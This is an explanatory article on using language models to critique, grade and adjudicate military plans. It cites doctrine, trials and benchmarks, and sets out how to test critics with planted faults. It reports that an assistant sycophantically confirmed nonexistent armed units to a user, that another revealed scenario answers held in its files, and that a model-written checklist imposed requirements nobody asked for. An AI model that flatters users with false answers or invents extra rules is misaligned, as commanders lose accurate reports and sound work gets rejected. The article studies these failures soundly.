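# Language models as critics and graders of military plans

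## How military plans are reviewed, and where a language model comes in

In military planning, a headquarters turns a mission into orders that its units can carry out. Officers on the commander's staff do most of this work, and other people then check the plan. Some challenge its assumptions, some play it through against an imagined enemy, and a commander decides whether to sign it. Since about 2023, researchers and some staffs have also given parts of this work to language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text in answer to a written request. The early effort went mostly into drafting plans, but the same programs can also review them. Anyone who wants to build such a reviewer, or decide how far to trust one, needs to know what human reviewers do.

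### From a mission to an order

The US Army calls its planning method the military decision-making process, and many allied armies plan in a similar way. The staff develops courses of action, which are possible ways to carry out the mission, each detailed enough to compare with the others.

| Step | What the staff does | Who checks, and what |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | Collects the order from above, maps and estimates; divides up the time available | The commander gives first guidance |
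| Mission analysis | Separates facts from assumptions, lists tasks and limits, states the problem | The commander approves the mission statement; a red team, where one exists, questions the assumptions |
| Course of action development | Works out several ways to do the mission | The staff drops options that are infeasible, incomplete or too much alike |
| Course of action analysis | Plays each option through in turns of action, reaction and counteraction | Officers playing the enemy look for the places where it breaks |
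| Comparison | Scores the options against criteria that it chose beforehand | Staff sections argue over the scores |
| Approval | Briefs the options and recommends one | The commander picks, changes or rejects |
| Orders production | Writes the order and its annexes | The staff compares the annexes with each other and with the order from above |

The order of these steps matters to a reviewer because officers who misread the problem during mission analysis base every later step on that misreading. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that errors made early in the process cause more and more trouble as planning goes on. Few people will want to hear about a mistake once the annexes are written, because many of them will have done careful work based on it.

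Staffs are short of time throughout planning. Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, writes in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that a commander and staff can typically evaluate only two or three courses of action. Gallitelli expects software to offer dozens from the same starting point, but somebody still has to read them. If drafting takes seconds, review becomes the slow part of planning, and that alone would push staffs towards automating review.

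### Red team, wargame and senior review

The checks in the table fall into three kinds, which do different work.

A red team challenges the reasoning behind a plan. Gerber (2026) describes the practice in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* Now a researcher at RAND, Gerber served in 2012 and 2013 on the red team of US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East. That team looked for biases, such as expecting an enemy to behave as the planners would, and for blind spots, such as logistics, allies or civilians. Above all, it looked for unexamined assumptions that the whole plan depended on.

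In 2013, Gerber recalls, the command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon fall. The red team disputed both assumptions. It was right about both, since the Taliban took Kabul in 2021 and Assad held on until December 2024. But Gerber is a former member of the team and would naturally choose examples in which it was right.

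A wargame tests the plan against an opponent. Somebody plays the enemy, and somebody adjudicates, deciding what happens when a move meets resistance. Wargames are good at finding faults of execution, such as a crossing that the enemy can close or a fuel convoy that arrives a day late. They are much worse at finding a false premise, because the players usually inherit the planners' premises. Gerber makes the same point about partner forces, whose strength a wargame may take as given. Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded the US Army's V Corps in the invasion of Iraq, remarked during the campaign that the enemy was "not exactly the enemy we war-gamed against". Oren (2026) quotes this remark in *Maximize Your Returns* to argue for red teams.

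In senior review, the commander or a higher headquarters decides whether to approve the plan. The senior officer rarely reworks the analysis. This check adds authority because one person accepts the risk and answers for it. However, that person can review only the material they receive. According to Gerber, no rule in 2013 required planners to show decision-makers the alternatives that the red team had raised.

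The phrase "red team" can confuse newcomers because soldiers use it both for people who critique a plan and for people who play the enemy. The British *Red Teaming Handbook (2021)* covers enemy-playing "red cells" in a separate annex. US usage is looser, and cyber units also use the phrase for people who break into networks. A company that offers an "AI red team" might therefore be selling a wargame opponent, a hacking tool or a critic of assumptions. Good performance in one of those roles is very weak evidence of good performance in the other two.

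One part of the doctrine on human red teams is directly relevant to choosing a machine reviewer. In a 2016 note, summarised in FAS's *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff called for red teams independent of the main planners and of the intelligence staff. They wanted red teams to be organisationally, physically and intellectually separate from the intelligence staff, including separate chains for approving each group's products. They worried that the same institutional pressures would otherwise shape both the analysis and the criticism of it.

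### Why human red teams became scarce

The Army's school for red teams, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, grew out of the planning failures in Iraq. Gerber and Oren date its founding to 2004, while the U.S. Army (2014) dates it to 2006. Gerber writes that within a decade of its founding, many of the large US regional and functional commands had adopted similar methods.

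In October 2020, the school's director, Mark French, announced that the Army would stop funding it on 1 October 2021 and move its $2.5 million to other priorities. Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020) published the statement, in which French also said that the whole Department of Defense would lose the ability to train red teamers. That was somewhat overstated, since some instruction survives in special operations, in cyber units and in scattered courses and online modules, but no school has replaced Leavenworth.

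The sum was small by Pentagon standards. Coffee or Die Magazine compared the closure with a new university consortium on hypersonic weapons, worth $20 million a year, and described it as part of a wider shift in focus from counterinsurgency to Russia and China. The same shift had just led the Army to close its Asymmetric Warfare Group.

Oren, an Army Reserve officer who has managed force structure, checked how much red teaming remained in the Army. On 5 September 2024, the Army's database listed 235 posts for qualified red team members across the active force, the National Guard and the Reserve. That is about one for every four thousand soldiers, and a listed post may not be filled by a trained person. By Oren's count, the Army's main planning manual mentions red teaming ten times in more than 400 pages, compared with 61 times in the Marine Corps equivalent.

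Gerber attributes the decline to short deadlines, thin resources, a dislike of being challenged and a lack of procedure. In 2013, Central Command's planners acknowledged the red team's alternatives, but they had no process for turning them into contingency plans without an explicit order, and no incentive to further complicate their work. Many commands later dropped the teams that questioned their own side while keeping the cells that imitate the enemy.

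The scarcity of trained red teamers is part of the case for automation, because a battalion that will never have one could start using a language model right away. But a model only supplies criticism, which Central Command did not lack. If a staff is free to ignore findings, more of them will not help unless a rule requires someone to answer each one.

Gerber and Oren both think people are still needed. Gerber expects AI in planning to make unexamined assumptions more dangerous, because they can sound so confident in a model's output. Oren cites a 2023 article by Major Stephen Houghton on a Marine Corps Forces Reserve exercise in which ChatGPT played the red team. Its advice looked impressive at first but did not form a coherent strategy. That result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far stronger. The exercise also involved inventing moves in a wargame, which is a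 different task from finding the weak assumption in someone else's plan.

The debate also lacks a quantitative comparison of plans made with and without a red team. Oren relies on interviews and historical cases such as the deception before the Normandy landings, and Gerber calls for the commands to study what works. Anyone building a reviewing model will therefore find no ready figure for how many faults a good human team catches.

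### What a model does when it judges text

Developers train a language model on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. The usual design, called a Transformer, relates each word to the others in the passage, even when they are far apart, as Gallitelli explains. A fuel figure in the body of a plan can therefore affect how the model processes a march distance in an annex. Nothing in this design is specific to judging. To get a review, a person or a program sends the model an instruction, the plan and usually some criteria, and the model writes the review as a continuation of that text.

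A score comes out in the same way as any other text. Suppose the request asks for a mark from 1 to 5, and the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the answer "3", 0.5 to "4" and 0.2 to "5". Software that always takes the likeliest answer returns 4. Software that draws at random according to those probabilities returns 3 in about three runs out of ten and 5 in about two, for an identical plan. A builder who can see the probabilities may prefer the weighted average:

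0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.9

All three numbers are more safely treated as predictions of the mark an assessor would give a document like this one than as measurements. These predictions may closely follow the quality of the plan, or that of the prose instead.

Recent models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, which often helps with long or numerical problems. This does not fully solve what Gallitelli calls the black-box problem, because the written reasons may not be the ones that produced the mark. A model given only the plan can check whether it is consistent with itself and with what the model learned in training, but not whether it accounts for recent events, such as a flood that destroyed a bridge last week.

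A reviewing model can do three jobs:

- **Critic.** It finds faults and explains them. This is closest to the work of a red team, and a human can check the findings one by one. The faults it misses leave no trace.
- **Grader.** It gives a score, a ranking, or a pass or fail. This resembles the staff's comparison of options, and it leaves a human much less to check.
- **Adjudicator.** It rules on the outcome of moves in a wargame. Each ruling becomes the starting position for the next turn, so a bad one spreads.

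*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) shows what a staff has to work with when no language model does any of these jobs. This early drafting system, from the US Army's research laboratory, used GPT-4 Turbo to write courses of action within seconds. A human commented on the drafts, and a modified version of the video game StarCraft II scored them. In the game, 16 friendly units had to cross a river and destroy 17 enemy units. A plan earned 10 points for each friendly unit that advanced over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed or pulled back across. Losing a tank unit to destroy an infantry unit therefore scored zero, and so did losing a scout to destroy artillery. The game's standard program controlled the enemy units, which drove to fixed positions and fired at whatever came into range.

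Gallitelli compares this arithmetic to the body counts of the Vietnam War. The points leave out civilian harm, the enemy's will to fight and bad information, and they may score a bloody frontal attack above a manoeuvre that avoids the fight. A language model can read a paragraph about civilians or morale and take it into account, which is much of its appeal as a grader. A builder has to test whether it weighs such a paragraph as an experienced officer would.

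### Who wrote the plan, and who reviews it

The drafting model writes all or part of the plan, and the reviewing model checks it. One model may do both, and a staff with only one approved system on its classified network may have no other choice. That staff can still either request the review in the same conversation, where the model has its earlier reasoning in context, or start a new conversation that includes only the finished plan.

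A second arrangement uses two models from the same family, such as a large and a small one from the same developer. They tend to share training data and methods, and sometimes the developer has trained one on the other's output. Models from different developers share less, but they still overlap because every large developer uses much the same public text.

In the last arrangement, people write the plan and a model reviews it. Because no model drafted the plan, the reviewing model has no drafting model's errors to share or output to favour. But purely human plans are becoming rarer, because an officer may write the concept and have a model fill in the annexes. Unless the staff records which passages came from which model, it cannot tell afterwards which of these arrangements it used.

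The Joint Chiefs' argument for independent review broadly applies to machines too, since a reviewer that shares the drafter's training is unlikely to notice what the drafter overlooked. How unlikely depends on the models, and intuitions about human staffs are not enough to determine it.

### How far military use had gone by late 2026

By 2026, language models were being used in real operations, mainly for work other than plan review. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting software, had recently added frontier language models to its older image recognition. According to an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, image recognition had raised the number of targets that staffs could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. US forces struck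 more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. Steckler still describes most military AI as narrow aids for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and finds that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success.

Planning and wargaming with language models are more common in schools and laboratories. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) describes a wargame with AI at the Army's Command and General Staff College in November 2025, and the GenWar project at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which uses language models to generate and review scenarios. The article says the college's exercise led to faster work and a better grasp of doctrine among novice planners, and it urges the college to make such games the default from the 2026–2027 academic year. *Agentic Warfare*, from Scale AI, the company that leads the Pentagon's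 Thunderforge planning project, proposes that the force start with bounded staff tasks such as developing and wargaming courses of action. Scale AI has an obvious interest in that advice, though it also asks for common evaluation and rigorous testing of those uses.

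## Asking a model to find faults in a plan

A staff can get a critique of its plan in about a minute by pasting it into a language model and asking what is wrong. The model will usually list plausible faults whether the plan is good or bad. It takes more preparation to get a useful critique, which finds the serious faults and presents them in a form that officers can check in the time they have.

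### What the critic reads

Besides the plan, a critic needs the order from the higher headquarters to find a task that the staff forgot, and the intelligence estimate to find an enemy battalion that the plan leaves out. It also needs the staff's assumptions. These often disappear between mission analysis and the finished order, so the critic's builder may have to recover them from earlier briefings.

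*Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by an instructor and two students at the Army's Command and General Staff College, describes how they prepared a model for a wargame. They chose one comparable to GPT-4.1 that could take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once, and gave it doctrine manuals, the operation order and handbooks on both sides' capabilities. Uploading whole files used up that capacity, so they first converted most of the documents into structured text. They warn that the output depends on current data, above all the task organisation, which lists the units under each commander. For example, a model given yesterday's list would report that an engineer company is missing when it had arrived overnight.

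Maps are a particular problem because much of a plan exists only as lines on one. The builder should write out the positions, route lengths, river crossings and bridge load limits that the plan depends on, because a model may otherwise invent them. Bryce Goodman, who leads the Thunderforge project for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, gives the example of a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. His example appears in an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*.

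Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* that their assistant, given only a general description of a guarded site, placed the main entrance on the north side, where there is water. At other times it acknowledged that it lacked this information.

Users can ask the model for better behaviour in the prompt. DVIDS, the US military's media service, published a sample prompt for a corps staff (2026) that tells the model to cite the sources provided, and to stop and ask when information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. Such instructions are worth including but unreliable. Price and colleagues told their assistant exactly which units it had, one of each type, and it still confirmed to a user that more armed units were available.

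### What to withhold, and which role to assign

The user had asked whether more armed units could be sent to a threat, and Price and colleagues link the false answer to the tendency of language models to support the user's opinion. A builder should therefore withhold the staff's verdict from the model, including its scores for the options and any hint of which one the commander prefers. The prompt must still include the commander's intent, because it states what the operation must achieve and the model has to check the plan against it.

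The author's name, rank and unit should also be removed, along with any sign that a particular model drafted the text, since a model may favour its own writing. Nobody seems to have measured how much these details change the faults a critic finds in a military plan, but removing them takes almost no effort.

The wargame at the staff college suggests a subtler source of bias, the amount of detail in the prompt about friendly actions. For one course of action, the team's prompt described every friendly action in detail, and the model's rulings consistently favoured friendly forces. For the next, the team ran two copies of the model side by side, giving one the same kind of detailed prompt and the other only the main effort and the key tasks. The staff found the rulings from the shorter prompt far more realistic.

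The team concluded that too much detail had constrained the model's reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the prompt's many friendly actions outweighed the little information it contained about the enemy. The evidence is one comparison in one game, judged by the staff. But a model asked to criticize a plan is given the same imbalance, because plans mostly describe what friendly forces will do. Someone building such a system cannot cut that material, but can add an equally detailed account of what the enemy may do.

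The prompt should also assign a role. Because "red team" can also mean playing the enemy, a model given that role may start inventing enemy moves. In *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, Garinet and Murphy (2026) want AI to do this in training. For finding faults in a plan, it is safer to tell the model to look for faults without rewriting the plan or playing the enemy, and to return an empty list if nothing is wrong.

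Even a well-written role has a limited effect on a model's judgements. The staff college told its model to be an impartial adjudicator, but the model still favoured the friendly side under the detailed prompt. The team nevertheless recommends such models as red teams, partly because they lack "friendly bias". That claim is hard to reconcile with the team's own result for the first course of action.

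### What each finding must contain

A finding such as "the logistics plan may be optimistic" (an invented example) is useless because no one can show that it is wrong. Each finding needs five parts.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Passage | Engineer annex: "Bridging company departs 0400, arrives at river 0530" |
| Fault | The company cannot arrive before 0630 |
| Evidence | The route is 50 km long and the movement table sets a speed of 20 km an hour, so the journey takes two and a half hours |
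| Consequence | The lead battalion, due to cross at 0600, waits on the bank within range of enemy artillery |
| Way to check | Measure the route on the map and ask the engineer officer for the convoy's real speed |

This format saves time even when a finding is wrong. Before any officer reads the finding, a short program can search the plan for the quoted passage and discard the finding if the passage does not appear. The staff can use the stated consequences to start with the findings that could get people killed and leave formatting errors for later.

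In the third turn of the staff college's wargame, asking the model for its reasoning exposed an assumption the staff hadn't noticed they were making. Three friendly companies had to pin down more than five defending ones. The model ruled that the friendly force would keep 75% of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40%, which the staff thought far too optimistic. When they asked why, the model cited the full air and artillery support available to the attackers and the effects listed for such support in the doctrine tables. The staff had assumed those effects would be marginal. They reran the turn on that assumption, and friendly combat power came out at 55%.

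The rerun shows that the ruling responded sensibly to its inputs, but the true figure for such an attack remains unknown. The team goes too far in saying that the rerun proved the model's logic sound. It did expose an assumption that the officers could then argue about, which a score of 75% alone would not have done.

### One critic, several specialists, or only questions

The simplest design is a single general critic that reads the whole plan. It can detect a disagreement between the fire support annex and the movement table because it has both. The staff also has only one list of faults to check.

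*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) gives some reason to doubt the value of a model's criticism to experts. It describes planning exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in 2024 and 2025, in which a small number of students could use a language model. Officers working in their own specialty often found its output redundant. An artillery officer was much more eager to use it when the exercise put him in a logistics or information post. These are impressions from surveys and usage records, and models have improved a great deal since. Still, they suggest that a general critic may appeal most to the officers who are least able to tell when it is wrong.

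Thunderforge instead divides the work among specialists. Scale AI has led the project since March 2025, with Microsoft and Anduril as partners. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, the first prototypes were to go to the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, and the system was also to draft plans and run wargames of alternative courses of action.

The IEEE Spectrum article describes several agents, which are language models set up to carry out tasks with other software. The agents critique a war plan in parallel across different military domains and flag weaknesses that planners have neglected. They then combine their analyses into one view for the staff. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of this in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. A month earlier, a senior official there said the command was already using a language model to assess courses of action, according to Defense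 One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

Specialists may have an advantage, since a logistics critic, for example, can work from consumption tables and a narrow list of questions without the rest of the plan taking up space in its input. But if every specialist runs on the same underlying model, dividing the work adds focus more than knowledge. Some of the worst faults also involve more than one specialty, as when the artillery plan depends on a road that the logistics plan has filled with trucks, so a builder who chooses specialists still needs one critic that reads the annexes together. Software that merges the findings should record which critic each one came from, so that the staff can see which specialist produces the false ones.

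The main performance claim for Thunderforge since then is about speed. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that summarised a Breaking Defense item in October, reports that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster in independent tests, with output at least as good as that of control groups. It does not name the testers. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for the company's eBook, claims a 36% cut in all strategic and operational planning time, although mission analysis is only one of seven planning steps. Neither source reports how many faults the agents found or missed.

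The Pentagon has not waited for that evidence before buying. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reports that it gave Scale AI a contract in May for data analysis and decision support, five times the size of one from the previous September.

A model can also be used to write only questions about a plan. Three captains from the 3rd Brigade, 101st Airborne Division, describe in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point how their staff tried this during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The brigade's executive officer had an AI tool write pointed questions about each part of the plan and took them to the meeting where the staff synchronises its work. One question was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. The captains call this their most underappreciated use of AI.

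A needless question does little harm because the staff can answer it and move on, whereas a false statement in an official-looking report can send an officer to fix a sound annex. But a model can keep producing questions about almost any plan without detecting a fault. The captains do not report how many questions led to a change in the plan. A builder can make questions more useful by requiring the model to cite the passage that prompted each one.

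These designs work well together. A staff could use a general critic to find contradictions and arithmetic errors, since it can quickly prove or disprove those findings. It could add a specialist critic if an officer can check its output, and use questions for assumptions about the enemy or allies, where no document contains the answer.

### The errors at Fort Polk

The same brigade used AI much more heavily for drafting, and its experience shows what a critic will have to catch. A plans officer talked through the operation for about twenty minutes, and the staff had a first draft of the order half an hour after he finished. The brigade produced three complete orders, each in roughly 23 hours.

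The drafts contained errors that were easy to miss. The captains list wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (map lines marking the stages of an advance) and invented names for control measures (the boundaries and points that coordinate units). Some time and distance calculations were off by thirty to sixty minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat the output as validated. The captains warn that any one of these errors could have led a unit to miss a link-up or fire on its own side.

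They give no count, and nobody can identify every error that the section chiefs missed. Much of this list can be checked without a language model. A simple program can compare every unit and control measure in the draft with those in the higher headquarters' order, and a calculator can redo the march times. Running these checks first lets the critic concentrate on faults that require reading and gives the staff fewer findings to judge.

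The captains also recommend naming a person to validate each class of product. When the model is a critic, that means deciding beforehand who checks its findings on logistics and who checks those on intelligence, because a list assigned to the whole staff is likely to go unread.

### What it costs to read a model's advice

Every fault a model reports takes attention away from something else. Price and colleagues measured this effect in a trial by CAE, a simulation company, and Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Their assistant suggested next steps in a live situation rather than critiquing a written plan, so the results are only indirect evidence about critics.

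Ten CAE employees without military experience guarded a simulated site using a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. Each person played four sessions. Two had five threats that came one after another, and the other two had fourteen that could overlap. The assistant was available in one session of each kind. One OpenAI model wrote an overall plan at the start, another turned it into a suggestion whenever the situation changed, and a third answered questions.

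| Average result | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Five threats: investigated | 100% | 96% |
| Five threats: resolved | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Fourteen threats: investigated | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Fourteen threats: resolved | 42.1% | 41.4% |

The only significant difference between the two columns is the fall from 83.6% to 67.1%, which means that people in the busy sessions left about two more threats uninvestigated when they had the assistant. Eye-tracking data suggest that the assistant distracted participants. They spent about 20% of their time looking at it, and about 25% less time watching the simulation than before. They asked it only about one substantive question per session.

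The participants were novices, the task was simple, and the suggestions arrived as dense text from models that are now old. A better interface might solve much of the problem, and a planning staff has hours to work, while these players had seconds. It would still be unwise to send officers a critic's new findings while they work. Chapa and Cantu propose fixed checkpoints for AI output, such as mission analysis, the comparison of options and the risk assessment. These suit a critic well because the staff can set aside time to read its findings.

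### Testing a critic with planted faults

To count the faults that a critic misses, a builder has to create some whose location is known. OpenAI tested critics of computer code this way in 2024, using programs into which people had inserted bugs. The same method works for a plan:

1. Take a plan from a past exercise that experienced officers have already reviewed and corrected.
2. Have an officer who did not build the critic insert faults and write a key, which states where each fault is and what a finding must identify to count.
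3. Run the critic on the altered plan, and separately on the original.
4. Give the findings to officers who have not seen the key, and have them mark each one as valid or false.
5. Match the valid findings to the key.

The answer key must be stored where the model acting as critic cannot access it. Price and colleagues had given their assistant files that described the coming threats, and users found they could ask it what would happen next. The researchers rewrote the prompt to forbid this, but whether this worked seemed to depend on the model version.

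Suppose an officer plants 10 faults and the critic returns 25 findings. Of these, 7 are planted faults, 5 are other real faults that nobody had noticed, and 13 are false.

- Planted faults found: 7 ÷ 10 = 70%, so the miss rate is 30%
- Valid findings: (7 + 5) ÷ 25 = 48%
- Checking time at six minutes each: 25 × 6 = 150 minutes

The staff spends 78 of those minutes on false findings. Overall, it spends twelve and a half minutes for each real fault, which is well worth it if one of them would have stranded a battalion. Two and a half hours is about a ninth of the time the Fort Polk brigade took to produce an entire order. Checking 25 findings from each of five specialist critics would take twelve and a half hours, more than half of the brigade's time, although several officers could share the work.

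The false-alarm rate is the share of sound statements that the critic marks as faulty, and it can be low even when 52% of the findings are false, as they were here. Suppose the plan contains 200 separate statements, of which 15 are faulty (the 10 planted faults and the 5 others). If each of the 13 false findings concerns a different sound statement, the false-alarm rate is 13 ÷ 185, or about 7%. A critic can thus be right about 93% of the sound statements and still produce a list that is mostly wrong, because a plan contains far more sound statements than faulty ones. A vendor who quotes only the 93% omits the share of findings that are false, which determines the staff's workload.

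The critic found 5 real faults. If it finds real faults at the same 70% rate as planted ones, the plan had about 7, so about 2 remain. That estimate is probably too low, since people tend to plant faults that are easy to describe, and the faults that survived an earlier review are likely to be subtle.

Ten faults are too few to measure reliably how well a critic finds them. If it finds 7 of 10, its long-run detection rate could plausibly lie between about 40% and 90%. If it finds 70 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 60% to 78%. A builder can reach 100 faults by spreading them over ten or more plans.

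The mix of faults matters as much as the number. The Fort Polk errors are good examples of clerical faults, but others should be harder, such as a missing evacuation route or an unstated assumption that an ally will hold a flank. A critic that finds all six clerical faults but only one of four bad assumptions still scores 70%, even though it is useful mainly for proofreading. Separate results for each kind of fault would show this.

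It also helps to give the altered plan to some officers working with the critic and to others working without it, to see whether the critic helps a staff catch more than it would unaided. Scale AI has called for comparisons of this kind in every major US military wargame that uses AI, with risk identification as one of the measures. The company, whose own product is one of the current pilots, writes that these pilots produce "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine or procurement.

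None of the accounts of Thunderforge, Fort Polk or the staff college gives a miss rate or a count of false findings. Outside the military, *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured a related problem, the damage done by acting on unneeded criticism. The researchers studied agents that operated simulated apps, did household tasks in a text-based world and shopped online. At each step of a run, they inserted one of four kinds of help and let the agent continue to the end. One kind was a critic, which checked the work so far in a copy of the environment and proposed a corrected next action, or proposed nothing if it found no fault.

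All four kinds of help lowered the average score on the app tasks when the agent was already on course to succeed. The worst kind lowered it by 0.14 with one model and 0.32 with the other, on a scale where 1 is full success. Nobody checked the advice before the agents received it, so the harm should be smaller for a careful staff. The result is still a good reason to run the critic on unaltered plans too, and to count the sound passages that officers change because of its advice.

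Li and colleagues did better with a program that intervened selectively and limited how often it disturbed successful runs. It raised scores by an average of 7.8 points out of 100 over leaving the agents alone. They also found that the signals that best predicted a run's failure were poor guides to the step where help would do the most good. A critic might similarly be right that a plan is weak but wrong about where, so the test should give no credit for a general warning.

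A staff will have to repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes, which may happen with little notice. In March 2026, Indo-Pacific Command was working to make its systems independent of any one model after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust* (2026). A staff that has kept its altered plans and their answer keys can test a replacement critic in a day or two.

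## Choosing how the model scores plans and how much discretion it has

A staff needs a grader if it wants help deciding which of three courses of action a commander should choose, or whether a plan is good enough to send forward, because a list of faults does not settle either question. Before picking a model, the builder has to choose the form of the grade and how far the model may depart from written rules, and both choices can matter as much as the model itself.

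### One score for each plan

The simplest grader reads one plan and returns a number. It works even when a plan has no rival, and the staff can set a pass mark. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, graded reports on simulated battles this way at a Chinese defence-electronics company. Three people and three models marked each report from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness, practicality and layout, with weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. A report with marks of 8, 7, 6 and 9 would score:

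0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.4

With these weights, raising layout by three points is worth as much as raising accuracy by two, which few commanders would want.

The people's and the models' scores agreed when one report was much better than another, but agreed less when the reports were close in quality. For one type of report, the people gave the work of three drafting models average scores of 7.27, 7.23 and 8.17. The grading models gave the same work 7.70, 7.57 and 7.73, which put the third model only 0.03 points ahead of the first, although the people clearly preferred the third model's work.

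Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found the same weakness on a much larger scale. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot requests from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, and two answers to the same request tied about two-thirds of the time. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, which many builders would accept, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same request. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between requests, because some had better answers all round. Choosing the top-scoring answer to each request gave only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have given.

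A model that can tell a good division order from a bad one may still be nearly useless for choosing among three courses of action for the same mission. A builder should test the model on the comparison the staff will make.

Pass marks also do not transfer between models, so a staff that changes its model has to set the pass mark again. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), three Claude models graded security reports on invented computer systems whose flaws the researchers all knew. When only the top mark on a five-point scale counted as a pass, the smallest model passed 12.5% of the correct reports, the middle one 56.2% and the largest 79.2%.

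### A choice between two plans, or a ranking of many

A builder can instead give the model two plans and ask which is better. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers this way, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21% to 61%. GPT-5 could evidently distinguish between answers that it had scored the same. Both shares are somewhat inflated, because 500 of the pairs were easy ones that included a deliberately bad answer. The advantage of comparison was also less dependable when the model had to pick the best of four answers.

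The better of two plans may still be unacceptable. If neither course of action gets fuel across the river, the model will pick one anyway. A staff can avoid this by first checking each plan against the limits it must not break, then comparing only the plans that pass.

The model can rank several plans by comparing every pair. Ranking *n* plans this way takes *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons, which is 3 for 3 plans and 276 for 24 plans. Running each comparison in both orders, for reasons given below, raises the total for 24 plans to 552. That may be practical for short summaries but not for full orders with annexes.

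*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), which ranks exam questions by difficulty, recommends comparing only some of the pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This statistical method gives each plan a strength *s*, and the chance that plan A beats plan B is:

*s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

A plan of strength 3 should beat a plan of strength 1 three times out of four. The software finds the strengths that best fit the observed results, so it can rank two plans the model never compared directly if they have opponents in common.

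Ranking plans by comparing them in pairs may give a different order from ranking them by individual scores. *RankJudge* (2026) used both methods to rank models by how well they judged conversations. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.81, roughly agreeing on which models were good but not on their exact order. A staff that needs to know which of its top two plans is better should have the model compare them directly.

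### Checklists

A checklist breaks the grade into narrow yes-or-no questions. The best military example is *MA-Bench*, a test of mission analysis by Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Scale AI. In each of ten invented crises, a model reads ten to twelve documents and writes a brief. A grading model then checks the brief against 74 to 170 items that planning experts wrote for that crisis.

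The items carry different weights. A critically important item is worth 9 points, an important one 5 and a slightly important one 2. The experts also listed specific mistakes, such as treating an uncertain attribution as fact, which cost 5 or 9 points. The score is the points earned minus the penalties, divided by the most points a brief could earn. Suppose a very short checklist has two critical items, two important ones and one slight one, for a maximum of 30. A brief that misses one critical item and makes one 5-point mistake scores:

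(9 + 5 + 5 + 2 − 5) ÷ 30 = 0.53

The main advantage of this form is that it catches omissions, which made up at least 60% of the failed items. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". Nothing in that phrase is false, so a grader that looked only for errors would probably have passed it.

The grading model is not given the source documents, which keeps it from replacing the experts' reading of the crisis with its own but also from detecting anything they forgot. Writing more than a hundred grading items for one crisis takes far more time than most staffs have. A practical substitute is a standing list of what doctrine requires in any plan, plus one item for each task in the higher headquarters' order.

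Several tests outside the military suggest that checklists make grading more consistent:

- In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a model graded 30 answers about computer code five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 items.
- In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), on biomedical research questions, a fixed checklist raised the correlation between different grading models from 0.35 to 0.82.
- In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), removing the middle mark from a three-level scale raised agreement between models and people by about 20 percentage points. Some of that rise is automatic, since two graders agree by luck more often when they have fewer options.

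Military researchers use checklists too. In *WARBENCH* (2026), for example, three models grade military decisions against checklists designed by experts in military law.

A consistent checklist can still set the wrong standard. Asgari and colleagues compared a human-written checklist of six items per system with a model-written one of twelve. Both caught every flawed report, but the human-written list passed 96% of the correct reports and the model-written list only 4%. The model had added requirements that weren't part of the task, such as recommending a fix. Changing the grading model changed the results by only a few points. An officer therefore needs to remove from a model-written plan checklist anything the commander did not ask for.

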